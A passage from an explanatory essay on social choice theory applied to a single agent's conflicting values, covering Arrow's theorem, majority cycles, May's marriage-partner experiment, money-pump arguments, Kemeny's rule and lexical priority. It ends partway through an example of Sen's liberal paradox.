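# Social choice theory applied to the conflicting values of a single agent

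## Treating one agent's values as voters

Social choice theory is the study of methods for turning the preferences of several people into one collective preference or decision. Economists and philosophers built it to analyse elections, committees and judgements about social welfare. The same mathematics applies to a single agent who ranks options by several standards, such as a person who compares jobs by pay and by how interesting the work is. Each standard takes the place of a voter, and the agent's overall preference takes the place of the election result.

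The field's central theorem also applies to a single agent's values. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who published it in 1951, listed a few conditions that a good method of combining rankings would seem to meet, and proved that no method meets all of them. An agent that has only such rankings must therefore give up at least one condition, and its behaviour depends on which one.

### Fragmented values

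Here, a value is a standard by which an agent ranks or scores options. An agent's values are fragmented when it has several and they do not derive from a single utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the agent prefers more.

In *The Fragmentation of Value*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979) contrasted the variety of a person's reasons with the "singleness of decision". The reasons may have nothing in common, yet the person can do only one thing. Nagel distinguished the resulting conflicts from hard decisions that more facts would settle, such as choosing between chemotherapy and surgery when nobody knows which works better. In what he called a practical conflict, the agent may know the facts and have identified the pros and cons, but still be unable to combine them in one judgement. The agent cannot even judge that the pros and cons balance, because that would require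 them to be comparable.

An earlier version of the essay, Nagel's 1977 commentary on a paper about the professions, uses a medical example. A physician has obligations to the current patient, but also to medical research and teaching, which help future patients at some risk or discomfort to the current one. The worst cases are dilemmas, in which each of two incompatible actions has decisive support. Someone can toss a coin between evenly balanced options and lose nothing, but in a dilemma either result means acting against reasons that nothing has outweighed.

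Nagel doubted that a fixed order of precedence among values could resolve such conflicts, because a large amount of a lesser value will sometimes outweigh a small amount of a greater one. Nor did he think a common denominator was the right general method. He relied instead on judgement, in the sense of Aristotle's practical wisdom, which shows itself in particular decisions and not in general principles. The obvious complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) presses, is that a faculty for simply seeing the right answer is mysterious and may only move the problem elsewhere. Social choice theory offers a way to press further. If a wise person's verdicts depend in some regular way on how each value ranks the options, then those verdicts follow a rule, whether or not the person could state it, and one can ask what properties such a rule can have. (Nagel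 might well deny the "if".)

An agent that maximises one utility function can care about many things. It might paint for the sake of beauty and read for the sake of knowledge, but value each only for the amount of a single underlying good it yields. Its hard choices are then problems of measurement and arithmetic. Because utilities are numbers, the agent can rank any two options, and if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.

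Philosophers disagree about whether human values are fundamentally plural. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that they are, because people can reasonably regret what they gave up even after choosing correctly, which seems odd if they only took more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka answered that regret doesn't require plural values, since someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another can regret that the second person got none. Regret therefore probably doesn't settle the question, but the problem of combining values arises either way, because it requires only an agent that has several rankings and no exchange rate between them when it must choose.

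A person may be able to rank options overall even without an exchange rate between their values. Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable things, which share no unit of measurement, from incomparable things, between which no relation such as "better than" or "as good as" holds. For example, a person may judge one job better than another without having a common unit for salary and meaning. Arrow's theorem concerns how far such judgements can follow a general rule.

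### From voters to values

Arrow's framework starts with a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite list of voters. Each voter has an ordering of the options, a ranking that allows ties and is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). Applying the framework to one agent means replacing these terms as follows.

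| Choice by a group | Choice by one agent |
|---|---|
| Voter | Value |
| Candidate or policy | Option |
| Profile: one ranking for each voter | Profile: one ranking for each value |
| Voting method | Aggregation rule |
| Collective ranking | Overall preference |

The framework uses only rankings, not how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. Arrow left out strength because he thought it made no sense to add a quantity in one person's mind to a quantity in another's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. That reason does not apply directly to a single agent, whose concerns for pay and for leisure are in the same mind. A pluralist could instead justify leaving out strength by claiming that the two concerns have no common unit. If an agent does have an exchange rate between them, the framework discards useful information.

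Kenneth May applied Arrow's framework to individual preferences in 1954, within a few years of the theorem. In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause developed the idea in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*, a chapter in Jon Elster's collection *The Multiple Self*. The title alludes to Faust's complaint that two souls live in his breast. Krause later used the word "character" for the method by which an agent with several rankings chooses (Vienneau, *Faustian Agents*, 2010). The term is useful because it separates what an agent values from how it combines those values. Two people could rank every job identically on every value and still take different jobs because their characters differ.

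### Three jobs and a cycle

Suppose an agent must compare three jobs, A, B and C, and has three values: pay, meaning and leisure. The values rank the jobs like this.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Meaning | B | C | A |
| Leisure | C | A | B |

An obvious way to combine the rankings is to compare the jobs two at a time and prefer whichever is better on more values. A is better than B on pay and leisure but worse on meaning, so A wins by 2 to 1. B beats C by 2 to 1, on pay and meaning. But C beats A by 2 to 1, on meaning and leisure, so the preferences violate transitivity, which would require A to be preferred to C.

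The result is a cycle in which the agent prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785 while studying votes. Each value alone has a best job, but no job is best overall, because for every job there is another that the agent prefers.

If the agent compares the jobs in sequence and keeps the winner each time, the order of comparison determines which job it chooses, even though the jobs and its values stay the same. If it starts with A against B, it keeps A, which then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, it keeps B, which then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, it keeps C, which then loses to B.

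In this example, each job ranks first on one value, second on another and last on the third. Because of this symmetry, any rule that treats the values alike and the jobs alike has no basis for ranking one job above another. If the rule produces an ordering, it must be a three-way tie.

The same pattern also arises in engineering design. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, describes a case that contains it twice. Four designs, a to d, have increasing power. From best to worst, they rank a, b, c, d by weight, c, b, d, a by power-to-weight ratio, and d, a, b, c by cost. Each ranking is unremarkable on its own, but if c is removed, a, b and d form the same pattern as the three jobs, and if b is removed instead, so do a, c and d.

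### The theorem and its conditions

Majority counting is only one rule, and an agent might hope to find a better one. Arrow considered every possible rule at once. In the five conditions on the aggregation rule below, the values are numbered from 1 to *n*, and *x* and *y* stand for any two options.

1. Unrestricted profiles: the rule gives a result for every possible list of *n* orderings of the options.
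2. Complete and transitive output: the result is always an ordering, possibly with ties.
3. Pareto principle: if every value ranks *x* strictly above *y*, so does the overall preference.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each value compares *x* and *y* in the same way in two profiles, the overall preference also compares them in the same way in both.
5. No dictatorship: there is no value whose strict preference for *x* over *y* becomes the overall preference for every pair of options and in every profile, whatever the other values' rankings.

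If an agent has at least two values and at least three options, then by Arrow's theorem no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Any rule that meets the first four makes one value a dictator.

The result requires at least two values and at least three options. With a single value, the Pareto principle makes that value a dictator. With only two options, majority counting meets every condition, because a cycle needs at least three. Three options have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so three values can produce 13³, or 2,197, different profiles. A rule that meets the first two conditions assigns one of the 13 orderings to each profile. There are 13 to the power of 2,197 such rules, and every one fails at least one of the other three conditions.

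Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements that express citizens' sovereignty and rationality, not as self-evident truths. Rationality plausibly applies to one agent as much as to a society. Sovereignty does not, because values such as pay and leisure are not citizens, and an agent that ignores one of them wrongs nobody. The conditions therefore need new arguments when applied to a single agent, and some are easier to defend than others.

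Arrow thought a voting rule should handle every possible combination of preferences because a society might choose its rule before finding out what its members prefer. Similarly, an agent choosing between jobs might decide how to combine pay, meaning and leisure before it knows how the jobs compare on each. But Susan Hurley objected in 1985 that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way.

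The demand for an ordering is easier to defend when the voters are one agent's values. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting a society to show the consistency one expects of an individual. That criticism doesn't apply when the output is an individual's preference. Arrow's later defence still applies, since transitivity keeps the final choice from depending on the path that leads to it, and that dependence was the problem with the three jobs. Completeness is harder to defend. Nagel's practical conflicts are cases in which the agent cannot bring its values to any joint verdict, so a rule that always delivers one assumes that such conflicts don't occur.

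Arrow thought one could dispute the Pareto principle only on a philosophy of systematically denying people what they want. When the voters are values, there is nobody to deny, so this defence doesn't apply, but another seems at least as good. If the values cover everything the agent cares about, and one job is better on all of them, the agent has no reason left to prefer the other. Chang offers a possible counterexample, in which adding pleasure to a life and changing nothing else may unbalance the life and fail to improve it. A defender of the principle can reply that balance is another value, and that the unbalanced life ranks lower on it. This reply works, but it makes the principle less informative, since one can explain away any apparent violation by adding a value.

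People misread independence more often than any other condition. Suppose the agent discovers that job C pays more than it had thought, so that the ranking by pay is now C, A, B. No value's ranking of A against B has changed, so independence requires the overall preference between A and B to stay the same. This case is different from one in which the employer offering C withdraws, which shrinks the menu (the set of options available on one occasion) to A and B. Arrow himself blurred the difference by illustrating independence with a candidate who dies after the polls close, which changes the options but presumably not the voters' preferences.

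The usual arguments for independence are much weaker when applied to a single agent. Arrow argued that a society cannot observe preferences among options it does not have, but a person can often tell how an unavailable job would compare on pay. Others defend the condition because rules that violate it give voters a reason to misreport their preferences, but misreporting is not a concern when the "voter" is a ranking of jobs by salary. The remaining case for independence is mostly convenience, because an agent whose rule meets the condition can compare two jobs without first ranking all the others.

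The no-dictatorship condition loses its political justification entirely when the voters are one person's values. A society that always follows one member treats the rest unjustly, but a person who always takes the better-paid job, and considers leisure only to break ties, may be narrow without treating anyone unfairly. The best remaining argument against dictatorship is Nagel's point about amounts. Most people who put pay first would still give up a few dollars for a great deal of meaning, so a rule under which pay dictates misdescribes them. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson similarly hold that dictatorship by one criterion is not rational in engineering.

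Arrow's theorem does not require the values to be equally important. That would be a strange assumption for one agent, and Maarten Franssen points out that equally important criteria are the exception in engineering decisions. Gaertner notes that one can represent a more important criterion by counting it more than once, but this helps little in the job example. If pay counts twice, A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, but A and C tie at 2 to 2, so the result is still not transitive. If pay counts three times, the result is transitive, but only because pay now outvotes meaning and leisure together on every pair, which makes it a dictator.

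Arrow's conditions also assume that every value ranks every pair of options, but a person's commitment to their children may favour one city over another and have no bearing on a choice between two research topics. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, restated the problem for values that leave some pairs unranked, and found that the difficulty persists. One of Binder's conditions is that when only one value ranks a pair, the overall preference follows it. Two values and four options are enough for this seemingly modest condition to produce a cycle. Suppose the first value ranks W above X and Y above Z, the second ranks X above Y and Z above W, and neither ranks any other pair. Only one value ranks each of these four pairs, so the agent prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, even though the two values never disagree about a pair. Binder also showed that such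 cycles need not arise if the values meet a requirement of mutual consistency.

### What an agent can give up

An agent with fragmented values can depart from Arrow's framework by dropping one of the five conditions, or by changing the kind of information the rule uses or the kind of result it produces.

- The agent can accept an overall preference that is not transitive.
- It can leave some pairs of options unranked.
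- It can let one value take precedence over the others.
- It can let its preference between two options depend on how its values rank a third.
- It can override the Pareto principle, and reject an option that is better on every value.
- It can restrict the profiles that its rule has to handle.
- It can use scores in place of rankings, with or without comparability, which is the assumption that levels or gains on one value can be meaningfully compared with those on another.
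- It can do without an overall ranking, and have a rule that only picks an option, or a lottery over options, from each menu.

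## Deciding by a majority of values: May's marriage experiment

Majority counting, the rule that produced a cycle among the three jobs, meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. It ranks every pair of options in every profile, though sometimes as tied. An option that is better than another on every value ranks above it. The ranking of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each value, and no single value determines every result. The mathematician Kenneth May wanted to know whether people decide this way, and whether their preferences form cycles as a result.

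### What the students chose

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations no utility function can represent people's preferences, even approximately. His evidence included an informal experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the descriptions of these partners.

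| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

These rankings have the same pattern as the three jobs. A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth. According to Moscati's *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004), May showed the students one pair at a time, on different occasions, and did not let them call the two equal.

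Seventeen students, or 27%, chose in a cycle, all taking A over B, B over C and C over A. Nobody produced the opposite cycle. May explained that these students had picked whichever partner was superior on two of the three criteria. The other 45 students gave transitive answers, and 21 of them ranked the partners by intelligence. So even on May's explanation, most of the class did not decide by a majority of the criteria.

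All 17 cycles ran in the direction majority rule predicts, so the attributes must have influenced the students' choices. If every student had tossed a coin for each pair, both cycles would have been equally likely, and the chance of all 17 running that way would have been about one in 131,000. The number of cycles is much weaker evidence, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles, so coin tossing would have produced about 15 or 16 among the 62 students.

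But a different habit would produce nearly the same choices. Suppose a student looks at only one attribute each time, chosen at random, and takes the partner who is better on it. This student picks A over B with probability 2/3, and likewise B over C and C over A, so May's cycle appears with probability 8/27 and the opposite one with probability 1/27. In a class of 62, that makes about 18 cycles in May's direction and two in the other. The whole class can't have chosen like this, because only about nine students would then have ranked the partners by intelligence. Some students could have, though, and their cycles would then have come from shifts in attention rather than a stable cyclic preference.

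Repeating the questions would have helped to tell the two habits apart. The sociologist Arnold Rose repeated his in a study published in 1957, in which 74 students judged which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13. As Moscati recounts, only three students avoided cycles, but more than 90% of the cycles in the first round did not recur two months later. Rose blamed carelessness and the lack of an "equally serious" option. Other writers criticized May's experiment for lacking a similar option. Neither carelessness nor indifference explains why May's 17 cycles all ran the same way, but Rose's result is a good reason not to infer a lasting preference from a single round of answers.

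May's design has other limits. The choices were hypothetical. May supplied both the attributes and the rankings, so the experiment cannot show whether students would have cyclic preferences among people they had assessed themselves. Since everyone faced the same three partners, it also cannot show whether the 17 would have followed the majority in a different profile.

Later evidence on cyclic preferences in general is mixed. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed existing data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals was lacking. The data included Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, in which cycles arose because people ignored small differences. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna designed sets of simple lotteries to provoke cycles. They found that a cycle could be the most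 common pattern even after they allowed for random variation in the choices of people with transitive preferences.

### Choosing when no option is best

With the three jobs, an agent that kept the winner of each comparison ended up with a different job depending on the order of the comparisons. The job left out of the first comparison always wins, so a recruiter who wants the agent to take B only has to offer B last.

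With four jobs the agent can do worse. Add job D, which ranks just below B on every value.

| Value | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | D | C |
| Meaning | B | D | C | A |
| Leisure | C | A | B | D |

The agent starts with B, which loses to A. C then beats A, and D beats C on pay and meaning. The agent ends up with D, but B is better than D on all three values. The final choice therefore violates the Pareto principle, although none of the individual comparisons did.

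Requiring a larger majority does not always prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine one option that is better than another on eleven of twelve equally important dimensions. A rule that ranks the first option higher can produce a cycle when there are twelve options, however tempting that ranking is. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gives a version with a hundred options, in which 99 of 100 values favour each step of the cycle. Because each value ranks the options in an ordering, it must oppose at least one step of any cycle, but these objections can be distributed so that each step meets only one. To rule out cycles among *k* options, the rule must require a share of the values greater than (*k* − 1)/*k*. For three jobs that is more than two thirds, so an agent with three values needs unanimity and has no verdict on any pair about which its values disagree.

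### How often cycles arise

When three values each rank three jobs without ties, 12 of the 216 (6³) possible profiles, or one in 18, produce a majority cycle. Consider the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At least two values must support each of these three steps, which requires at least six agreements in all. One ranking can agree with at most two steps, so each value must agree with exactly two, and no two values can oppose the same step. The rankings must therefore be A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which can be assigned to the three values in six ways. The opposite cycle accounts for the other six profiles.

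This count assumes that each value is equally likely to produce any ranking, independently of the others. Regenwetter (2002) observed that results about majority winners usually rest on a hypothetical distribution of preferences, and an agent's real values may be far from independent. If well-paid jobs also tend to be meaningful, cycles become rarer, because two values that produce the same ranking form a majority on every pair. Cycles cannot occur if the rankings are single-peaked, which means that the options can be arranged along one line so that each value ranks them lower the further they lie from its top option in either direction.

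Shortlisting, by contrast, makes cycles more common. People seldom agonise over a job that is worse than another on everything they care about, since they have usually ruled it out already. Of the 216 profiles, 102 contain no such job, including all 12 that produce cycles. For an agent that deliberates only when all three jobs are serious contenders, the rate is therefore 12 in 102, or nearly 12%, about double the original figure.

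### The money pump

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent with less than it had. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) traces it to an example in a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Suppose the agent holds job A, and a dealer can arrange swaps for $100 each, too little to change how the jobs rank by pay.

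1. The dealer offers C in exchange for A. C is better on meaning and leisure, so the agent pays.
2. The dealer offers B in exchange for C. B is better on pay and meaning, so the agent pays again.
3. The dealer offers A in exchange for B. A is better on pay and leisure, so the agent pays a third time.

The agent has job A again and $300 less, and the dealer can start over.

In the first swap, pay already favours A, so a higher fee changes nothing for an agent that only counts values, and C still wins by two values to one. If money matters to the agent only as part of pay, it would hand over $100,000 as readily as $100. This flaw comes from ignoring amounts, not from cycles. Nagel made the same complaint about fixed orders of precedence.

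A common reply is that the agent can foresee the later trades. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who pointed out that someone in this position "may well reject the offer and thus stop the pump". The agent can decide when to stop by reasoning backwards from the last trade. It predicts that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A minus the fees. It prefers C to that, so it would refuse the second swap. The first swap is then a choice between A and C, so the agent pays once for C, which it prefers to A, and stops without having been exploited.

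Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a series of offers that defeats this reply, even though the agent knows the whole series in advance. The agent again starts with A. The dealer first offers to let it keep A for a small fee. If it declines, the dealer offers B for A, and if it declines that too, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

The agent again reasons backwards. It would take C at the last offer, so at the second it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus the fee and B, and the agent prefers A minus the fee. It pays the fee to keep a job that it could have kept for nothing by declining all three offers. If the preferences remain cyclic when the options differ in cost by one cent, a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars.

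An earlier money pump by Rabinowicz, in which the dealer repeats any offer the agent refuses, also works against agents with foresight. But unlike the newer version, it requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally in the future even after it has made an irrational choice.

The agent can still escape the pump through resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended and in which the agent adopts a plan at the start and sticks to it. An agent that resolves to decline every offer keeps A without paying, although at the last offer it must turn down a job it prefers. Rabinowicz accepts that resoluteness works but denies that rationality requires it. He also doubts that being open to exploitation is enough to make a preference irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, instead blames the preferences for the loss, since each choice is reasonable given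 them. Most agents probably have less to fear from the pump than from job offers that happen to arrive in an unlucky order, because the pump needs a dealer who makes the right offers in the right order.

### Whether a cycle can be reasonable

The economist Gordon Tullock rejected May's interpretation in *The Irrationality of Intransitivity* (1964), arguing that the supposed preferences contradict themselves. Someone who is said to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A must still prefer one option, say A, when choosing from all three. But then they prefer A to C, so the claim that they prefer C to A was false and their preferences were not cyclic.

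May's data cannot answer Tullock directly, because the students never chose among all three partners at once. But Tullock's argument assumes that whoever picks A from three options would also pick A over C when only those two are available, and a defender of cycles denies this. Rabinowicz treats a preference as a judgement about which option is worth choosing from a pair, and leaves open what is worth choosing from a larger set. Tullock's argument does not rule out the cycles Rabinowicz calls benign, in which the agent can still make a rational choice from the whole set, perhaps because all the options are equally worthy. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if the agent cannot make such a choice.

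The political scientist Hannu Nurmi goes further and holds that cycles can result from acting on good reasons. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* compares three universities by publications, teaching and external impact, and the rankings follow the same pattern as those of the three jobs. The grounds for preferring the first university to the second differ from those for preferring the second to the third, so Nurmi sees no reason why the preferences should be transitive. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, agrees that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

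Nurmi's argument explains how a sensible person could reach each verdict. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole cycle, because the three verdicts together rule out every university and so don't help someone who must choose one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a case where cyclic choice is clearly right. If runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, a gambler should back A against B, B against C and C against A. The gambler can't be money-pumped in the usual way, since nobody who has bet on a race between A and B will pay to switch to C, who isn't running. But the value of a bet depends on the opponent, while the value of a job mostly doesn't depend on which other job the agent turned down, so this defence is hard to extend to the agent with three offers.

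### Repairing the cycle

An agent that still wants an ordering can look for the one that departs least from its majority verdicts. Nurmi distinguishes two ways to measure that departure. Slater's rule (1961) picks the ordering that reverses the fewest pairwise verdicts. Kemeny's rule (1959) also considers how many values support each verdict. For each pair of options, it counts the values that disagree with a proposed ordering, and it picks the ordering with the lowest total.

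For the three jobs, the ordering A-B-C conflicts with one value on A and B, one on B and C, and two on A and C, for a total of four. B-C-A and C-A-B also score four, and the remaining orderings score five. Kemeny's rule therefore returns a three-way tie between the rankings by pay, by meaning and by leisure, and the agent can break the tie only by adopting one value's entire ranking. Slater's rule gives the same tie. The online essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* repairs cyclic preferences by making the fewest changes to them, so its method can also return more than one ordering.

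Kemeny's rule is more useful when the majorities differ in size. Suppose an agent has seven values, of which three rank the jobs A-B-C, two B-C-A and two C-A-B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by only 4 to 3. Slater's rule still gives a three-way tie, because reversing any one of these results breaks the cycle. Kemeny's rule reverses the narrowest result, C's win over A, and selects the ranking A-B-C.

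The drawback is that the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the agent learns something terrible about job B, which drops to the bottom of all seven rankings. The order of A and C stays the same in every ranking, but the cycle is gone, and the rule now selects C-A-B. News about B has changed the agent's preference from A over C to C over A.

An agent who uses Kemeny's rule also can't compare two jobs without considering the rest. The simplest method is to score every possible ordering, and ten options have 3,628,800 orderings. The agent can't save effort by applying the rule to each pair separately, because with only two options it is the same as majority counting, and the cycle would return.

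## Ranking the values by priority: Doyle and Wellman on default reasoning

Majority counting weights every value equally and sometimes produces a cycle. An agent that wants an ordering in every case can instead rank its values and follow the highest-ranked one whenever it favors one option over another. The top value is then a dictator in Arrow's sense. The computer scientists Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman argued that a reasoner has little alternative if it wants a general rule that settles every conflict between its values.

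### Defaults that conflict

Doyle and Wellman studied default reasoning, in which a reasoner accepts a conclusion because it usually holds, and withdraws it if new evidence makes it doubtful. For example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't. Richard Nixon was both, so one default supports concluding that he was a pacifist and the other that he wasn't. A reasoner can often resolve such conflicts by following the more specific default, as when a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds, but here neither group is a subgroup of the other. Researchers call this case the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

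Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, treated such conflicts as a problem of social choice. The options are the possible interpretations of what the reasoner knows, and each criterion for drawing conclusions ranks them, as a value would. General criteria can conflict, just as single rules can. For example, someone estimating the chance that the New York Mets will win today wants data from past games that closely resemble today's, played at home with the same key players. But there may be so few of these that a larger, less specific sample gives a more reliable estimate.

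A cautious reasoner could respond to conflicting criteria by drawing no conclusion. Doyle and Wellman object with the example of a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food, and apples to hay. If it has to choose between a nearby bale of hay and a distant bucket of apples, it will starve waiting for its two values to agree.

They proposed five principles for a rule that combines criteria. Unlike Arrow, they allowed rankings with gaps.

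1. Collective rationality: for every possible list of transitive rankings, with or without gaps, the rule returns a transitive overall ranking, which may also have gaps.
2. Pareto principle: if at least one value ranks *x* above *y* and no value ranks *y* above *x*, the overall ranking puts *x* above *y*.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how the values rank those two.
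4. No dictatorship: no single value determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.
5. Conflict resolution: if any value compares *x* and *y*, so does the overall ranking.

This Pareto principle is stronger than Arrow's, since a single value's preference between two options settles their order if no other value ranks them the opposite way. Conflict resolution replaces Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking. It allows a reasoner to call two options equally good, but not to leave them uncompared.

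Doyle and Wellman extend Arrow's theorem to show that no rule satisfies all five principles. Limiting the criteria to ordinary default rules doesn't avoid this result, because six such rules are enough to produce all six strict rankings of three options. As a corollary, if a rule satisfies collective rationality, the Pareto principle and independence, then one value dictates over any set of three or more options whose conflicts the rule resolves.

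### How one value takes over

The proof is easiest to follow when every value ranks every option. Suppose pay ranks job A above job B, all the other values rank B above A, and the agent prefers A overall. By independence, the agent prefers A overall whenever the values divide over A and B in this way, which is enough to make pay a dictator.

An example with a third job, C, shows why. Suppose A pays the most and C the least, while every other value ranks B first, with A and C below it in either order.

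1. The agent prefers A to B, because this is the division in which pay prevails.
2. It prefers B to C by the Pareto principle, because every value ranks B above C.
3. It therefore prefers A to C, by transitivity.

The argument did not restrict how the other values rank A against C. By independence, the overall ranking of A and C depends only on how each value ranks those two. So whenever pay ranks A above C, the overall ranking does too, however the other values rank them.

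A similar argument replaces A with C. Let pay rank the jobs C, A, B, and let every other value put A last, with B and C in any order. The agent prefers C to A by the Pareto principle and A to B because pay prevails, so it prefers C to B. Repeating these two replacements shows that pay prevails for every pair of options, in both directions. The argument also works for a group of values that agree with each other.

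The remaining step is to show that some single value must prevail in this way. We start with a group of values that determines the agent's preference whenever its members agree. All the values together form such a group, by the Pareto principle. We split the group into two parts and use the rankings from the majority cycle: the first part ranks the jobs A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and any values outside the group rank them C, A, B. Both parts rank B above C, so the agent prefers B to C.

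If the agent prefers A to C, the first part of the group has overridden all the other values. If it doesn't, C is at least as good as A, so the agent prefers B to A, and the second part has overridden all the others. In both cases, a smaller group now always determines the agent's preference. The number of values is finite, so repeated splitting ends with one value, the dictator.

The proof uses conflict resolution when it compares A and C. If the agent may leave the two unranked, neither part of the group has to win, and there need not be a dictator. But the spreading argument does not require the overall ranking to be complete, so a value that dictates over one set of three jobs dictates over all jobs, even if the agent wanted to leave its other conflicts unresolved.

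### Values that leave gaps

When the values' own rankings have gaps, Doyle and Wellman's theorem is true for the less interesting reason that no rule can satisfy even collective rationality and the Pareto principle together, given two or more values and four or more options. Binder's *Plural identities and preference formation* describes a four-option cycle in which two values never disagree and only one of them ranks each pair. Doyle and Wellman's Pareto principle requires the overall ranking to follow whichever value ranks the pair, so the overall ranking contains the cycle. The corollary about dictators therefore has rules to apply to only when the values' rankings are complete.

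Binder also proved a more informative result from a weaker requirement. For each pair of options, there must be some value whose ranking of the pair becomes the overall ranking when no other value ranks it. Binder combined this with transitivity, unrestricted profiles, and a version of independence under which extra support never hurts an option. If there are at least three options, there is then one value whose preferences always become overall preferences, and any pair that value leaves unranked is also unranked overall.

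Letting a lower value fill the gaps in a higher value's ranking can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the top value ranks A above B and doesn't rank C against either, while the second value ranks the options B, C, A. An agent that consults the second value wherever the first has a gap prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cannot happen if the top value ranks options as equal instead of leaving them unranked, because if C were equal to both A and B, then A and B would be equal to each other.

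Doyle and Wellman discuss a logic by Brown and Shoham in which any two options that the top criterion leaves unranked stay unranked overall. They object that this can override a preference that no criterion contests. The objection is fair, but given Binder's result, the feature looks more like a consequence of requiring transitivity than a design mistake.

### What a fixed order does

Under lexical priority, an agent compares two options on its first value. If they tie, it compares them on the second, then the third, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters to break ties. If every value has an ordering, the combined ranking is also an ordering, so the agent avoids the cycles that majority counting can produce and the money pump.

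Doyle and Wellman concluded that any rule satisfying their other principles must take this form. Once the first dictator is indifferent, the same proof applies to the remaining values and yields a second dictator, and so on down the list. (Their own definition also makes a dictator's ties binding, which would forbid consulting the second value. The theorem needs the usual definition, under which only strict preferences bind.)

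Suppose an agent ranks pay first, meaningful work second and leisure third. It takes the better-paid of two jobs even if that job is worse on both other values, and adding a hundred lower-ranked values that favor the other job would change nothing. The size of the difference doesn't matter either, so an extra dollar a year outweighs any loss of meaning or leisure. Nagel objected to fixed orders of precedence for this reason.

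The lower values also rarely affect the choice. Suppose pay and meaning are independent and each has ten equally common levels. The agent then uses meaning in one comparison in ten, and leisure in one in a hundred. If the agent compares salaries to the dollar, pay will decide almost every comparison.

A fixed order of three values cannot reproduce majority counting among them, even when there are only two options and majority counting causes no problems. A new value could also go in any of four places in that order, and somebody has to choose the place by hand. Doyle and Wellman observed that researchers often resolved a newly found conflict by adding another criterion at the top. This gives the desired answer in the case at hand, but the new criterion also overrides all the others in cases that nobody has examined.

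Lexical priority can also produce an ordering that no utility function represents, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 for two continuous values. Suppose pay and leisure can each take any value within some range, and pay has priority. If a utility function existed, each level of pay would have its own interval of utilities, running from the utility of the job with the least leisure to that of the job with the most. These intervals could not overlap, because every job with higher pay ranks above every job with lower pay. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous range contains more levels of pay than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

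The problem disappears if the top value moves in fixed steps and the lower one is bounded. If pay comes in whole dollars and leisure has a score between 0 and 1, pay plus half the leisure score is a utility function that gives exactly the lexical ordering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a similar method to design an AI system that accepts human correction. The system has five separate utilities, including deference to humans, truthfulness and a bounded task reward, with gaps between their weights that keep the lower ones from outweighing the higher ones. Sometimes an agent doesn't need the full lexical ordering. One result in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) requires only that every forbidden action score below the best permitted one.

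### Letting each value rule its own domain

A dictator might be easier to accept if it were a different value for each subject. A person could choose what to eat based on health and whom to see based on friendship. Doyle and Wellman considered this arrangement and rejected it, using the liberal paradox, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen wrote about people who each have the final say over their own private affairs, but the argument also works for values.

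Here is one way to fill in their four-option example. The agent is choosing how to spend an evening.

| Option | Plan | Rank by health | Rank by friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dinner at a friend's home, refusing the cake she baked | 2nd | 4th |
| 2 | The same dinner, eating the cake | 3rd | 1st |
| 3 | A walk with an old friend who smokes all the way | 4th | 2nd |
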